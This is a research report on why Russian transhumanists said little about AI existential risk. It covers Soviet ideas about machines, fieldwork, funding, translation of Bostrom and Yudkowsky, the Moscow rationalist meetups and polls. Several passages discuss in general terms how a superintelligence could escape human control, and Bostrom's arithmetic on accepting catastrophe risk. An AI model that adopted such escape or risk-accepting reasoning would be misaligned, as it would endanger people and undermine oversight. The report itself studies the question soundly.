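Most leaders of Russian transhumanism grew up as the Soviet system was falling apart. Alexey Turchin was 12 or 13 when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, while its operators were running a safety test, and about 18 when the Soviet Union dissolved. These events gave people reason to distrust experts and planning. If technocratic optimism survived them, something must have sustained it.

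Soviet ideas about thinking machines may have reached later transhumanists through books. Publishers reissued Shklovsky's book six times in Russian, most recently in 2006, three years after the Russian Transhumanist Movement began. Soviet visions of the future still have admirers, and amateurs have held contests for stories and pictures of a Soviet Union in 2061. But people can enjoy old pictures of Mars colonies without having any opinion about the control of AI.

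Valeria Pride studied physics in Moscow until 1984, when Germogen Pospelov and his colleagues were still explaining that a machine has no intellect of its own. She may have absorbed this idea from her teachers, though nothing she has said in public seems to confirm it.

The best candidate for a direct link between the Soviet debate and later transhumanism is the philosopher David Dubrovsky (born 1929), who argued with Ilyenkov in print in 1968 over whether the brain explains the mind. Four decades later he was supplying Russia 2045 with its theory. His principle that the same functions can run on different materials is very close to what Kolmogorov had said in 1961. The ideas he brought into the movement came from the side of the debate that believed machines could think.

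The transhumanists could hardly have adopted the majority view. Anyone who agreed with Berg that only living nerve cells can think would have to conclude that an uploaded mind could not think. To hope for Itskov's artificial brain, they had to reject the strongest Soviet reason for being calm about machines, which was that machines would never have minds. They could still inherit the belief that sensible people in positions of power can steer any technology. Danila Medvedev's open letter to the president and his wish for a world government with a transhumanist agenda show something of this belief, though an American with a plan for the future might have expressed the same ideas.

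The claim that Soviet optimism about machines reached the transhumanist movement is an inference from dates and similarities. Direct testimony from members would settle much of the question, but no Russian transhumanist appears to have said in print that a Soviet textbook, lecturer or novel taught them not to worry about machines, and it is not clear that anybody has asked.

There is a little evidence about engineers and scientists outside the movement. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020), two of whom work at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, compared national reactions to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. They write that China caught an AI fever, while students, engineers, scientists and managers in Russia took the news very calmly. The explanation from Soviet optimism roughly predicts this reaction among engineers,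 but it predicts less calm among the young, and the students were apparently as calm as their elders. The remark is also only an impression, and it concerns excitement and investment at least as much as fear.

The three mathematicians warn that leaving humanity's "last questions" to AI could end in a global catastrophe. They compare people who would do this to the boys in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, who worship a pig's head on a stick and come to commit murder in its name, though the head itself does nothing. They fear that people will treat a fast calculator as an oracle to escape responsibility for their own decisions. They had kept the Soviet idea that a computer doesn't really understand anything, but for them it had become a reason for alarm.

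## Fieldwork and funding

Russian transhumanists published for outsiders. The best record of what they discussed among themselves is an ethnography, a study based on months spent with the people it describes. *The Future of Immortality* (Bernstein, 2019) portrays the owners of a small cryonics firm, scientists who study ageing, amateur neurotechnologists and present-day followers of Nikolai Fedorov. Some of the people Bernstein met also paid for the movement's projects, so the book is also useful for studying its funding.

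### A year and a half among immortalists

Anya Bernstein came to the subject while preparing a university course on the anthropology of death. She had read an American study that described cryonics as a typically American practice, popular with libertarians who treated their own survival as an investment. In the summer of 2013 she visited KrioRus to see whether this was true in Moscow. She told Kuchinov that one of the first things the cryonicists did was send her to Fedorov's followers, who she hadn't known still existed.

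She decided the American explanation did not fit. Russians often froze their relatives first, and even their pets, and talked more about kinship and care than about insurance. The cryonicists told her that the state should offer preservation to everyone, like medical insurance, and that they ran a company only because nobody else would do the job.

Bernstein then spent a year and a half with the transhumanists, and kept following their arguments on Facebook after returning to the United States. They quarrelled about who should be saved. Svetlana Semenova, who led the Fedorov revival, refused to be frozen because she did not want to come back with a handful of chosen people. Mikhail Batin, the businessman who founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation, argued with Bernstein about whether anyone needed the social sciences, since he thought biology was enough. By 2017 he was describing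 transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, and he and Alexey Turchin were saying that capitalism could not deliver immortality.

Another dispute concerned the NeuroNet, a proposed network that would join human brains into a collective consciousness. Its Russian founders were Pavel Luksha and Timur Shchukin, who had earlier coordinated Russia 2045. Transhumanists rejected the idea because they wanted to survive as individuals. Bernstein says that Luksha and Shchukin were not really immortalists, since they cared about the survival of humanity as a whole. That is also the main concern of people who work on existential risk, but the NeuroNet was a plan to merge minds and did not address machines with goals of their own.

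Bernstein does not mention AI risk in the interview. Her book's table of contents lists sections on KrioRus, the Avatar project, the "war on aging" and the NeuroNet, but no heading refers to AI or its risks. The book may still discuss AI risk briefly, but it was evidently not a main subject.

Bernstein told Kuchinov that the image of the future was perhaps the transhumanists' weakest point. They took it for granted that there would always be electricity, servers for their digitised minds and someone to top up the liquid nitrogen. This is odd, because a frozen patient needs civilisation to keep going for decades, perhaps centuries, without one long interruption. People who had thought little about the nitrogen supply failing were unlikely to have considered the dangers of a hostile superintelligence in any depth.

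### What the fieldwork could miss

Bernstein's treatment of Turchin in the interview is a reason not to read too much into its silence about AI risk. He was the movement's specialist on human extinction, yet she mentions him as a critic of commercial medicine. She was studying bodies, death and time, and naturally remembered what her subjects had said about those. She also met people through KrioRus and its contacts, who would not have led her to the St Petersburg readers of LessWrong who were discussing AI safety by 2018.

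A similar study of Americans provides a rough check. Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* reviews Bernstein's book together with Abou Farman's *On Not Dying* (2020), about American immortalists who often lived on the edges of Silicon Valley. According to the review, Farman's subjects look forward to a superintelligent AI that will help make the cosmos intelligent. The review does not mention anyone fearing it, though some American transhumanists had been warning about such a machine for almost twenty years. If an account of American immortalists can leave out this fear, its absence from an account of Russian ones is weaker evidence than it seems that the Russians were unafraid.

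The fieldwork is still useful evidence. If Russian transhumanists had argued about AI risk as often as they argued about religion or the NeuroNet, Bernstein could hardly have missed it in a year and a half. Her account makes it unlikely that the worry was common and openly discussed, but it doesn't rule out that people occasionally mentioned it or that a few kept it to themselves.

### Who paid, and how much

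Dmitry Itskov was the movement's most famous patron, but his spending was modest. By June 2013 he had spent about $3 million promoting his vision, according to The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (2013). The press often called him a billionaire, but Fight Aging!'s *Neurotechnology and the 2045 Initiative* (2013) corrects this to multimillionaire. At the New York congress he pleaded with businessmen and governments to put more into life extension.

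Gizmodo's *Millionaire in the machine* reports that about 800 people attended that congress and paid as much as $750 each, so tickets brought in at most about $600,000. The main exhibit was to be a robotic copy of Itskov's head, but it never appeared. A spokeswoman said that it wasn't working properly and that "Dmitry doesn't like it". The initiative went quiet after the congress. The Center for Genetics and Society's *How Long Is Immortality?* found a website that claimed 33,816 members and had a few updates but no hint of a third congress.

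KrioRus depended on customers' fees. In the 2010s the firm charged about $36,000 to preserve a whole body and much less for a brain. If all 106 patients it had by 2026 had paid the whole-body price, they would have brought in about $3.8 million over some twenty years, or $190,000 a year. The real total must be lower, because many clients chose to preserve only the brain. The firm also had to keep buying liquid nitrogen indefinitely out of this income, which left little for research of any kind.

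Batin's Science for Life Extension Foundation matters more to the argument, though its budget does not seem to be public. Turchin, Russia's best-known writer on extinction, is its vice-president, according to Kuchinov. He and Batin also wrote a book on the subject together, *Futurology: 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe?*. The foundation may have paid Turchin only for his work on ageing. But if patrons such as Batin had drawn people away from AI risk, Turchin is the person most likely to have been affected, and he kept writing about it.

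The Russian state was late to support research on ageing, and most of its support used to go through small, ordinary science grants. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) conservatively estimates that the state-run Russian Science Foundation gave anti-ageing projects €215,000 between 2016 and 2020 and €1.8 million from 2021 to September 2025. Even the later figure is roughly 0.1% of the foundation's spending. One grant, worth up to €308,000, went to Maria Vorontsova, President Putin's eldest daughter, although other scientists cite her work much less than that of most grantees.

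In 2024 Putin announced a national project called "New Health Preservation Technologies", which aims to save 175,000 lives by 2030. It covers ageing, disease prevention, neurotechnology and organ printing. According to 15min's *192 mln. eurų*, the government has budgeted 17.954 billion roubles for it in 2027–2029, almost €192 million. In November 2026 the Greek site Madata reported $26 billion, more than a hundred times as much. The figures may cover different periods or sources of money, but the budget figure is safer to use.

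| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Itskov | 2011 to June 2013 | About $3 million |
| KrioRus clients | Mid-2000s to 2026 | At most $3.8 million (estimate) |
| Science for Life Extension Foundation | Active by 2010 | Unknown |
| Russian Science Foundation, ageing grants | 2016 to 2020 | €215,000 |
| Russian Science Foundation, ageing grants | 2021 to September 2025 | €1.8 million |
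| National project on health preservation | 2027 to 2029 | About €192 million, budgeted |

The state's programme is ambitious. Vorontsova has presented a plan in which people would first live to 85 or 90 and then go beyond the limits of biology, and Ynet lists a "vaccine against ageing" and growing organs in pigs among the project's aims. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that the Kurchatov Institute, headed by Putin's friend Mikhail Kovalchuk, has helped set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. But nearly all of the state's money arrived after the period this report seeks to explain. Russian transhumanists said little about AI risk in 2005 and in 2013, when the state funded almost none of their interests, so they cannot have kept quiet to please it.

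Itskov's money fits the dates better. But if it had kept people from working on AI risk, some of them should have turned to the subject once the 2045 Initiative faded. Shchukin, one person whose later career is known, turned to the NeuroNet instead. His case suggests that people's interests can change when their patron changes, but it gives no sign of a hidden concern about AI.

### Why an immortalist might accept the risk

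Patrons could also have believed the argument for AI risk and still preferred to go ahead with advanced AI. To use invented figures, someone who cares only about escaping death might have a 10% chance of doing so without advanced AI, and a 60% chance with it if the AI does not cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the risk of catastrophe is *x*, her overall chance with AI is 60% × (1 − *x*), which is better than 10% at any risk below about 83%.

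The result depends heavily on how much she expects from AI. If AI would raise her chance only from 10% to 15%, the limit falls to 33%. Batin, who once thought biology was enough, would have had less reason to gamble than someone who expected a superintelligence to do the biology for him.

Bostrom (2003) reached the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* because he counted people who do not exist yet. He assumed that our local group of galaxy clusters contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He was still willing to accept a very long delay for a slightly better chance of settling them at all, because galaxies last for billions of years.

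The less famous second half of the same paper is about people who care only for those who already exist or will exist anyway. They would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive, and Bostrom thought this should make them put more weight on speed. So the paper that made the best-known argument for putting safety first also explains why an immortalist might not accept it.

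More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to those people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the risk of failure, launching at once therefore raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true of any risk below 97%.

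This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work keeps lowering the risk. In his simplest version, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about 19%. At that point another year of waiting would lower the risk by about two percentage points, and people would lose about as much by dying in the meantime. Starting from a risk of 50%, it would take a little over nine years to get there. Starting from 20%, it would take about eight months.

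Bostrom argues that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, and usually less if they expect life to become much better. He thinks a pause is most useful once a dangerous system exists and researchers can test it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not recommend a policy, and he leaves future generations out of the calculation.

Bostrom finds that old and sick people lose more by waiting for superintelligence, so among Russian patrons, Putin, who is 74, has more reason to hurry than Itskov had at 32. But if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone would lose much less by waiting, and Bostrom says it might then make sense to launch in 50 years. Success in Batin's kind of research would thus have made it easier to be careful about AI.

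The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's conclusion abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead* he classes it as an argument for accelerating AI when the race towards superintelligence already threatens his life. The arithmetic also has a troubling implication. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three can live for 1,400 years counts as a gain in the simple model, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would refuse that trade, which suggests that adding up life-years leaves out something important about how people may treat one another.

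An immortalist who cares only about her own chances may not mind this objection. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) finds that even humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

But someone who accepts a risk can still have reason to reduce it. Suppose the woman in the invented example faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. Her chance of escaping death is 80% of 60%, or 48%. If safety research halved the risk without any delay, her chance would rise to 54%. Six percentage points is a large gain for someone whose chance without AI is only 10%, so she should be glad to pay for the research.

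She might accept a delay. If halving the risk takes five years and she has a 5% chance of dying in that time, her overall chance is 95% of 54%, or about 51%, which is still better than launching at once. For someone old enough to have a 30% chance of dying in those five years, the overall chance falls to 38%, so he should want to hurry. A cryonicist would lose less by waiting, since he hopes to be revived. The calculation can explain why an immortalist opposes a long pause, but it is a poor explanation for silence about AI risk, because it gives almost everyone a selfish reason to care about AI safety.

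There is also no sign that Russian transhumanists thought in this way. They put survival first and the future second, so they put off considering the dangers of technology. An immortalist making this calculation would have to estimate those dangers now.

### Peter Thiel and the missing proposal

A wealthy donor can want to defeat death and also fund work on AI risk, as the American investor Peter Thiel did. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing, and offered $100,000 in matching funds for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

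His example is weaker than it looks. That year he promised 35 times as much to ageing as to AI, so a poorer man with the same priorities might have given nothing to AI. The Institute also hoped at the time to build a safe superintelligence itself, which an immortalist could want for the cures it might find. Even so, if immortalist patrons in Russia ignored AI risk, their immortalism can't have been the only reason.

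The reason may simply be that Russia had very few rich immortalists. If one in 20 would pay for AI safety once he knew about it, there would be a 92% chance of finding at least one such funder among 50 people, but only a 14% chance among three. These figures are invented too, but with so few patrons, Russia could easily have ended up without a funder like Thiel even if rich Russians thought just as rich Americans did.

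Nobody seems to have published an account of asking a Russian patron to fund AI safety. Itskov would have been a promising person to ask. He told The Moscow Times that he wanted to "avoid any scenario that could damage humanity", and Anders Sandberg, whose research covered such scenarios, spoke at his congress. Sandberg or someone else may have raised the matter in private. Itskov would still have been hard to persuade, because he was short of money for his own project and told Fortune that its benefits would include discoveries in AI.

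Batin's co-author had been writing about AI risk for years, so Batin did not need an outsider to introduce him to the idea. He may have decided that ageing was more urgent, or that a small Moscow foundation could do nothing useful about AI. He could have made either judgement about where money does the most good while still taking the danger seriously.

Ordinary Russians did help fund a project close to the subject. Mikhail Samin, who now runs two small AI safety nonprofits, launched a crowdfunding campaign to print *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by the Singularity Institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. By Samin's account it was the best-funded such campaign in Russian history, and it paid for 21,000 three-volume copies. Raising money for a popular novel is easier than raising it for research, but the campaign's success shows that a project from Yudkowsky's circle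 could find thousands of Russian readers without a rich patron.

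## Language, translation and contact with the English-language debate

Alexey Turchin translated Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about AI into Russian, probably about ten years before Yudkowsky's novel appeared in print in Russian around the end of 2018. If the language barrier kept Russian transhumanists calm about AI, that translation should have started to change their minds.

### What arrived, and when

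Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* lists five of Turchin's translations. Two are companion chapters by Yudkowsky. One presents AI as a danger to all of humanity, and the other covers the mistakes people make when they judge large risks. The remaining three are Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks", his primer on the doomsday argument (a statistical case that humanity may end sooner than people expect), and an article on doomsday that he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark.

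The list has no dates, but Turchin probably made the translations between 2007 and 2010. He became active in the movement in 2007, and the page describes him as a student still working on his book and does not mention the job he took at the Science for Life Extension foundation in 2010.

The popular books appeared in Russian later. LiveLib, a Russian book site, lists a 2015 edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a year after the original. The publisher called it *Artificial Intelligence: Possible Paths, Dangers and Strategies*, and a 2016 edition has a slightly different title. Both titles omit the word "superintelligence", so someone browsing in a bookshop might have taken it for a general book about AI. Alpina Non-Fiction publishes *Our Final Invention*, by the documentary maker James Barrat, and *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

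| Work | English original | Russian version |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, "Existential Risks" | 2002 | Probably 2007–2010 |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk | 2008 | Probably 2007–2010 |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | By May 2023, when the e-book was on sale |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 2015 |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | By May 2023, when the e-book was on sale |
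| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Late 2025 or 2026 |

Volunteers also translated shorter introductions, with uneven results. They finished a Russian text of *Smarter Than Us*, by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, but the organisers then had to look for more volunteers to edit it. Readers of the Russian version of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an online book from the same circle, must still consult the English bibliography. The Gaidar Institute in Moscow published a translation of Julian Togelius' *Artificial General Intelligence* in the mid-2020s, and even then Vladimir Kosarev, a researcher at the institute, called it "one of the few books in Russian" to give a systematic view of the subject.

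Distance from the English-language debate can explain some of the lack of concern before about 2007, when a Russian needed good English and some luck to come across the argument for AI risk. It explains much less after that, because when Russia 2045 began in 2011, the main texts were already in Russian and their translator was active in the same small movement.

### Turchin's other circle

Turchin also helped run the meetings of LessWrong readers that began in Moscow in 2011 or 2012. *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018), by an organiser who posts as Berekuk, names "turchin" among those who ran the early ones. Berekuk joined in January 2013 and found the group a room at Yandex, the Russian search company where he worked. Attendance grew from eight or ten people to 30 or 40 by mid-2014.

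In September 2015 he and a friend opened Kocherga, a Moscow club where visitors paid by the minute, with tea, biscuits and lectures included. He covered most of its losses from a Yandex share bonus. By 2018 Kocherga held 40 to 50 events a month, and more than 150 people had taken its applied rationality courses. Volunteers had translated a few hundred essays for LessWrong.ru, which had about 800 visitors a day. The club was also in touch with Moscow's transhumanists.

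People close to the movement read Yudkowsky every week, but mostly for advice on how to think. Berekuk describes a typical week at Kocherga, with sessions on combinatorics, nonviolent communication and imagining how a plan might fail. The Sunday meetup covered Keynesian economics and decision theory. None of the sessions was about AI risk, though it may well have come up in the reading club or over tea.

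A smaller group cared about AI risk. Five or six members tried to start a local branch of effective altruism in 2016. Some of them thought AI safety was "the one true cause" and wanted to study mathematics and eventually move abroad to work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Others preferred local charity. The group dissolved for lack of time and a shared plan. Effective altruism in Russia then depended heavily on Alexey Ivanov in St Petersburg, who also organised meetups on AI safety.

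English-speaking readers also knew little about the Russian groups. Berekuk's article was LessWrong's first general report on them since March 2013, and he wrote it mainly because Kocherga was running out of money. Several English-speaking readers pledged $20 to $50 each. One was surprised never to have heard of the place, and others told him about grants he might apply for. He had estimated that an extra $1,000 a month would greatly improve the club's chances. There were people in California who would gladly have paid that but did not know about the club.

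### Who needed a translation?

Many people in these circles thought translation was nearly useless, because anyone able to contribute to the debate already reads English. One LessWrong reader had translated Yudkowsky's essays into Slovak, and by his account it had no effect. The few Slovaks who came to a meetup had all found the community in English. Similarly, Moscow's organisers wrote in a notice for a January 2017 meetup that most members had not found the group through the English site, but that those who had were very likely to fit in.

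The effective altruism group EA Russia also called translation "not a priority" in its 2018–2019 plan, *Plans and Goals*. Its members had already translated a career guide and some articles, and they thought many people now knew the basic ideas but had no close contact with the movement. They preferred weekend retreats and private conversations.

This objection is right about researchers, but it assumes that people who can read English will do so. Suppose 1,000 Russians could do useful work on AI risk and 950 of them read English well. If 2% of those 950 find and finish a long English essay, it has 19 readers. If 6% of all 1,000 would finish a good Russian version, it would have 60. Only three of the 41 extra readers could not have read the original. These figures are invented, but people do read more in their own language when they read for pleasure, and hardly anyone first learns about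 AI risk because their job requires it.

Teenagers are another exception. In 2018 EA Russia had the addresses of about 650 winners of national and international competitions in science and economics, and planned to send them Yudkowsky's novel. But readers did not get the argument from the novel alone. Kocherga handed out some 5,000 copies to 3,000 people. According to *Kocherga's leaflet*, most of them knew the book but knew little about LessWrong or effective altruism, so the club included a leaflet with each set.

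EA Russia worried that a poor translation could cause "lock-in", where the first version of an idea to become popular fixes its reputation for years. It thought Western researchers had come to see AI safety as a philosophical subject for people who dislike technology, while Russian researchers had not yet taken a public position. It therefore decided to present AI safety to the Russians as a technical problem, and to bring up human extinction only afterwards, in private conversation.

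A Russian group that rated AI safety outreach a high priority deliberately left the most alarming part out of its lectures. That was probably sensible, but it limits how much one can conclude from public silence.

### One word for safety and security

The Russian word for "safety", *bezopasnost*, also means "security". English has separate words for protecting people from a system (safety) and protecting the system from attackers (security). A Russian reader who sees *bezopasnost* next to "artificial intelligence" has to infer the meaning from context, and may think of hackers or the security services.

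The ambiguity shows when Russians write in English. T-invariant, a Russian and English outlet, introduced the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as an "AI security specialist" in *Where is artificial intelligence taking us?*, although he was then working on AI safety. The Russian security company Kaspersky took the danger seriously in *Artificial intelligence safety, or When to expect SkyNet?* (2015) and compared the remedy to a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. Its head of technology research doubted that anyone could restrain a machine once it had common sense.

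Russian *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", which probably caused some confusion, but this can't explain much of the lack of concern about AI risk. Swedish *säkerhet* has the same two meanings, yet Bostrom grew up in Sweden, and Turchin named the country as one of the main centres of work on existential risk.

It may have mattered more that the funders and research institutions worked in English. A Russian who wanted a grant or a research post had to apply in English to people who had never heard of Kocherga. Russian law also made this harder. EA Russia described the country's rules on non-profit organisations as hostile and chose to operate as a business, so it had to pay 13% tax on any grant from abroad.

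The argument did reach one wealthy Russian. According to EA Russia's plan, an unnamed "cybersecurity billionaire" paid for the translation of *Superintelligence* and wrote a foreword. He presumably heard about the book while it existed only in English. He seems to have had no connection with the 2045 Initiative or KrioRus, and paying for one translation is a much smaller commitment than founding an institute.

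### Sberbank and the last invention

The state-owned bank Sberbank, chaired by the technology enthusiast German Gref, is one of Russia's main investors in AI. The bank invited Bostrom to its conference, and by the summer of 2019 it had said that AI could be humanity's last invention. On 30 May 2019 Gref spoke first at President Putin's meeting on a national AI strategy, where Putin repeated that whoever has a monopoly on AI will rule the world.

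The phrase "last invention" sounds like a warning, but it can also be an argument for investment. It comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A bank can use the first half of Good's sentence as a reason to invest and leave out the condition about control. If the machine will do all later inventing for its owner, Russians have a reason to want that owner to be Russian.

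Sberbank accepts that machines can surpass people and shares Putin's belief that they will obey whoever owns them. This position is consistent if AI is a tool. The danger is then that someone else will build such machines first, which is a reason to hurry. Bostrom could have given an excellent talk without changing this view, because his audience could agree with everything he said about AI's power and still disagree about who would hold it. Russia's leaders may also have meant less by these remarks than they seemed to, since the strategy's budget was about $1.5 billion over six years, much less than other countries planned to spend.

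Inviting Bostrom did not commit the bank to his views. In 2024, a book series that carries the bank's name included the Russian edition of a work by the American neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who thinks fears of losing control of AI in the near future are unfounded.

### An engineer's reasons

The software engineer Ash Vardanian heard the argument in more detail in his 2018 interview in St Petersburg. He said he was going to the summer school in Prague mostly because it coincided with another trip.

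He thought that AI would probably become much cleverer than people, but that discussing such an AI was pointless because a weaker mind can't understand a stronger one. He compared people guessing at a superintelligence's plans to a worm trying to follow human thoughts.

If people can't tell what a superintelligence would do, that is a poor reason for calm, because they can't tell that it would be harmless either. A beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. The time to think about what a superintelligence might do is before anyone builds one.

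His other reasons were better. He was afraid of ordinary machine learning in the hands of states, religions and companies, all of which want more power. He pointed out that models fail on unusual inputs, which often matter most, and that nobody in a company understands the whole system, because a manager writes the task, an analyst the model and a programmer the library. He thought new supervisory bodies would not help, because bureaucracy had never saved anyone and governments had often used inventions against the wishes of the scientists who made them.

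The interviewer asked Vardanian whether he had read *Superintelligence*, and he replied that he hardly read any fiction. The interviewer then brought up "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 technical paper, and mentioned that changing a few pixels can fool an image classifier. Vardanian answered that engineers usually find a patch for each such problem, and that the patch treats the symptom rather than the disease. People who worry about AI risk often make the same complaint.

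He also said he preferred the "Soviet approach" of understanding a thing thoroughly before touching it to the playful Western one. He argued that nobody lets an intern at a nuclear power station press all the buttons, and he considered AI more powerful than nuclear energy. This is rare direct testimony about Soviet habits of mind, from an engineer outside the transhumanist movement. Those habits made him more careful, but his care was about training and competence. He wanted fewer and better engineers to build AI, and he trusted them to keep the greater good in mind.

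In June 2025 he added notes on how his ideas had aged. The notes cover the size of models, software and chips, but do not return to whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

Vardanian had heard the argument about AI risk in Russian, could read the papers in English, and was about to spend four days among people who worked on it. Like Danila Medvedev, who knew Bostrom's work by 2003, he is a counter-example to the idea that Russians would have worried about AI risk if they had been told about it.

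### Bostrom and Russell in Russian universities

Academic philosophers in Russia took up the subject late. In 2020 Vladimir Smolin of the Keldysh Institute reviewed Tegmark's popular book on AI in a Russian journal of epistemology, and gave equal attention to AI's dangers and benefits. One of the fullest Russian treatments is by Belobragina (2025), a postgraduate in Moscow, and appeared in the journal of a university near St Petersburg. The earliest Russian article she cites on existential risk from AI dates from 2019, a few years after *Superintelligence* came out in Russian and about a decade after Turchin's translations.

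This timing fits the idea that concern follows translation, but interest in AI was rising everywhere in those years, so Russian philosophers might have turned to the subject anyway. Belobragina also cites Bostrom's 2002 article in English, although Turchin had translated it into Russian. She either did not need his translation or did not know about it.

She understands the argument well. Following Bostrom, she lists four dangers of advanced AI: it could be copied many times, its abilities could jump without warning, it could begin to set its own goals, and nobody could predict its reasoning. She calls the third the key moment, when a tool becomes an autonomous agent.

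She then explains Russell's proposal. In what he calls the standard model, engineers give a machine a goal and count it as intelligent if it achieves that goal. He thinks this will fail with powerful machines because people can't state everything they want completely and correctly. His alternative has three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them mainly from how people behave. The uncertainty matters most because it gives the machine a reason to ask questions and let people correct it.

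Belobragina's own conclusion is much less technical. She recommends "digital humanism", a mostly European programme of public debate, responsible developers and a ban on leaving decisions about people's rights entirely to machines, though she admits that it offers no clear set of tools. She also calls the singularity inevitable, and says the mission of today's philosophers of technology is to preserve faith that people will keep AI under control, even though she presents four reasons to doubt that they will.

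She argues that transhumanists need advanced AI to achieve what they value, but that by regarding AI at its most advanced as a separate form of life, they could help bring about the catastrophe Bostrom describes. Russian transhumanists might have found this point uncomfortable.

Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024), in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, reject AI risk outright. They quote the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who finds recent progress terrifying and expects AI to far surpass humanity, and call this "technological hysteria". They hold that no non-human intelligence is or ever will be an independent actor. In their view, the danger comes from whoever controls the technology: large companies, intelligence services and people "often referred to as globalists". They suspect that much of the alarm in 2023 was an attempt to push up the price of technology shares.

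This is close to the Soviet view of the 1960s, but the paper draws on newer literature. It describes alignment, the work of making an AI's behaviour match what people want, as a process like bringing up children. It also cites a study on the fundamental limits of alignment. Its reply is that other technologies sometimes fail badly too, and that safety rules make such disasters rare and bearable. That argument works for failures that people survive and learn from, but losing control of a superintelligence might not be one of them.

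Grinin and colleagues recommend surprisingly strict rules. They want to limit what AI systems can do, open up their algorithms, break up monopolies and stop research on reading thoughts. They want the limits soon because loosening a rule later is easier than imposing one. Someone who feared a rogue superintelligence could agree with most of this. But Grinin and colleagues distrust English-speaking companies so much that they treat a warning from one as evidence of a marketing campaign, and a better translation would not change that.

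### Concern that moved abroad

Russians who were persuaded of AI risk tended to leave the Russian-language debate. In 2007 Nickolai Leschov, who comes from a family of Leningrad engineers, discovered Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky was then blogging. He worked at MIRI as assistant to its director from 2012 to 2014. The AI enthusiasts in the Moscow group of 2016 hoped to do much the same.

EA Russia's plan measures success by how many Russians work at DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and two university centres, in Oxford and Berkeley, and how many safety-minded people work in Russian technology companies and the armed forces. Placing Russians abroad makes sense for reducing the risk, since the most advanced systems were being built there. But a group that persuades three people a year and helps all three emigrate has no more researchers in Russia after ten years than it had at the start, which makes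 Russians look less concerned about AI risk than they are.

Mikhail Samin, who ran the campaign to print Yudkowsky's novel, now argues about AI mainly in English, with policymakers and on forums. One of his nonprofits makes educational material and advertisements about the risk of extinction. He also still tries to reach Russian readers. By his account, he bought 1,500 copies of the Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the Russian title in the official press kit is equally blunt) and emailed an offer of the book to 1,700 competition winners who had earlier received the novel from him. Within days he had sent out 173 printed copies and 43 e-books. About 13% had accepted, which is a high rate for an unsolicited email, though the recipients had all accepted a free book from him before.

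Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led more people to leave. Kocherga had closed its rooms during the pandemic and continued online for two years. After the war began, Berekuk left the country and the project was, in his words, "mostly dead". He has since shut down the remaining chats. LessWrong.ru was still online in November 2025, and its news page carried untranslated posts from the English site.

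Emigration took away a Sunday meeting place and the few organisers who knew both the Russian students and the foreign funders, though anyone can still download the texts. It probably also ended any realistic chance of placing people with ties to Western AI safety groups in Russian state companies. Emigration cannot explain why the transhumanists of 2005 or 2013 were calm about AI, but it makes the reasons harder to study now, because many of the people who once worried about AI in Moscow no longer live there.

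## Surveys and public statements in Russia

If Russians in general are calm about AI, the transhumanists' calm may not need a separate explanation. Opinion polls and officials' speeches allow a rough check of whether the country has some general reluctance to worry about machines. They date from the 2020s, when chatbots were already in the news, so they aren't evidence of what Russians thought while Dmitry Itskov was planning artificial bodies.

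### The same questions in two countries

In May 2026 VCIOM, a state-owned Russian pollster, asked Russians questions from an American survey and published the results as *AI that worries (Americans) and excites (Russians)* (2026). The figure that best fits this title comes from www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power*, which reports that only 15% of the Russians rated the risks of AI as very high. In the original survey, by Pew Research Center (2025), 25% of Americans did.

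Adding the people who called the risks "high" nearly closes the gap. The table shows Pew's figures alongside the Russian figures that VCIOM, www1.ru and TASS reported.

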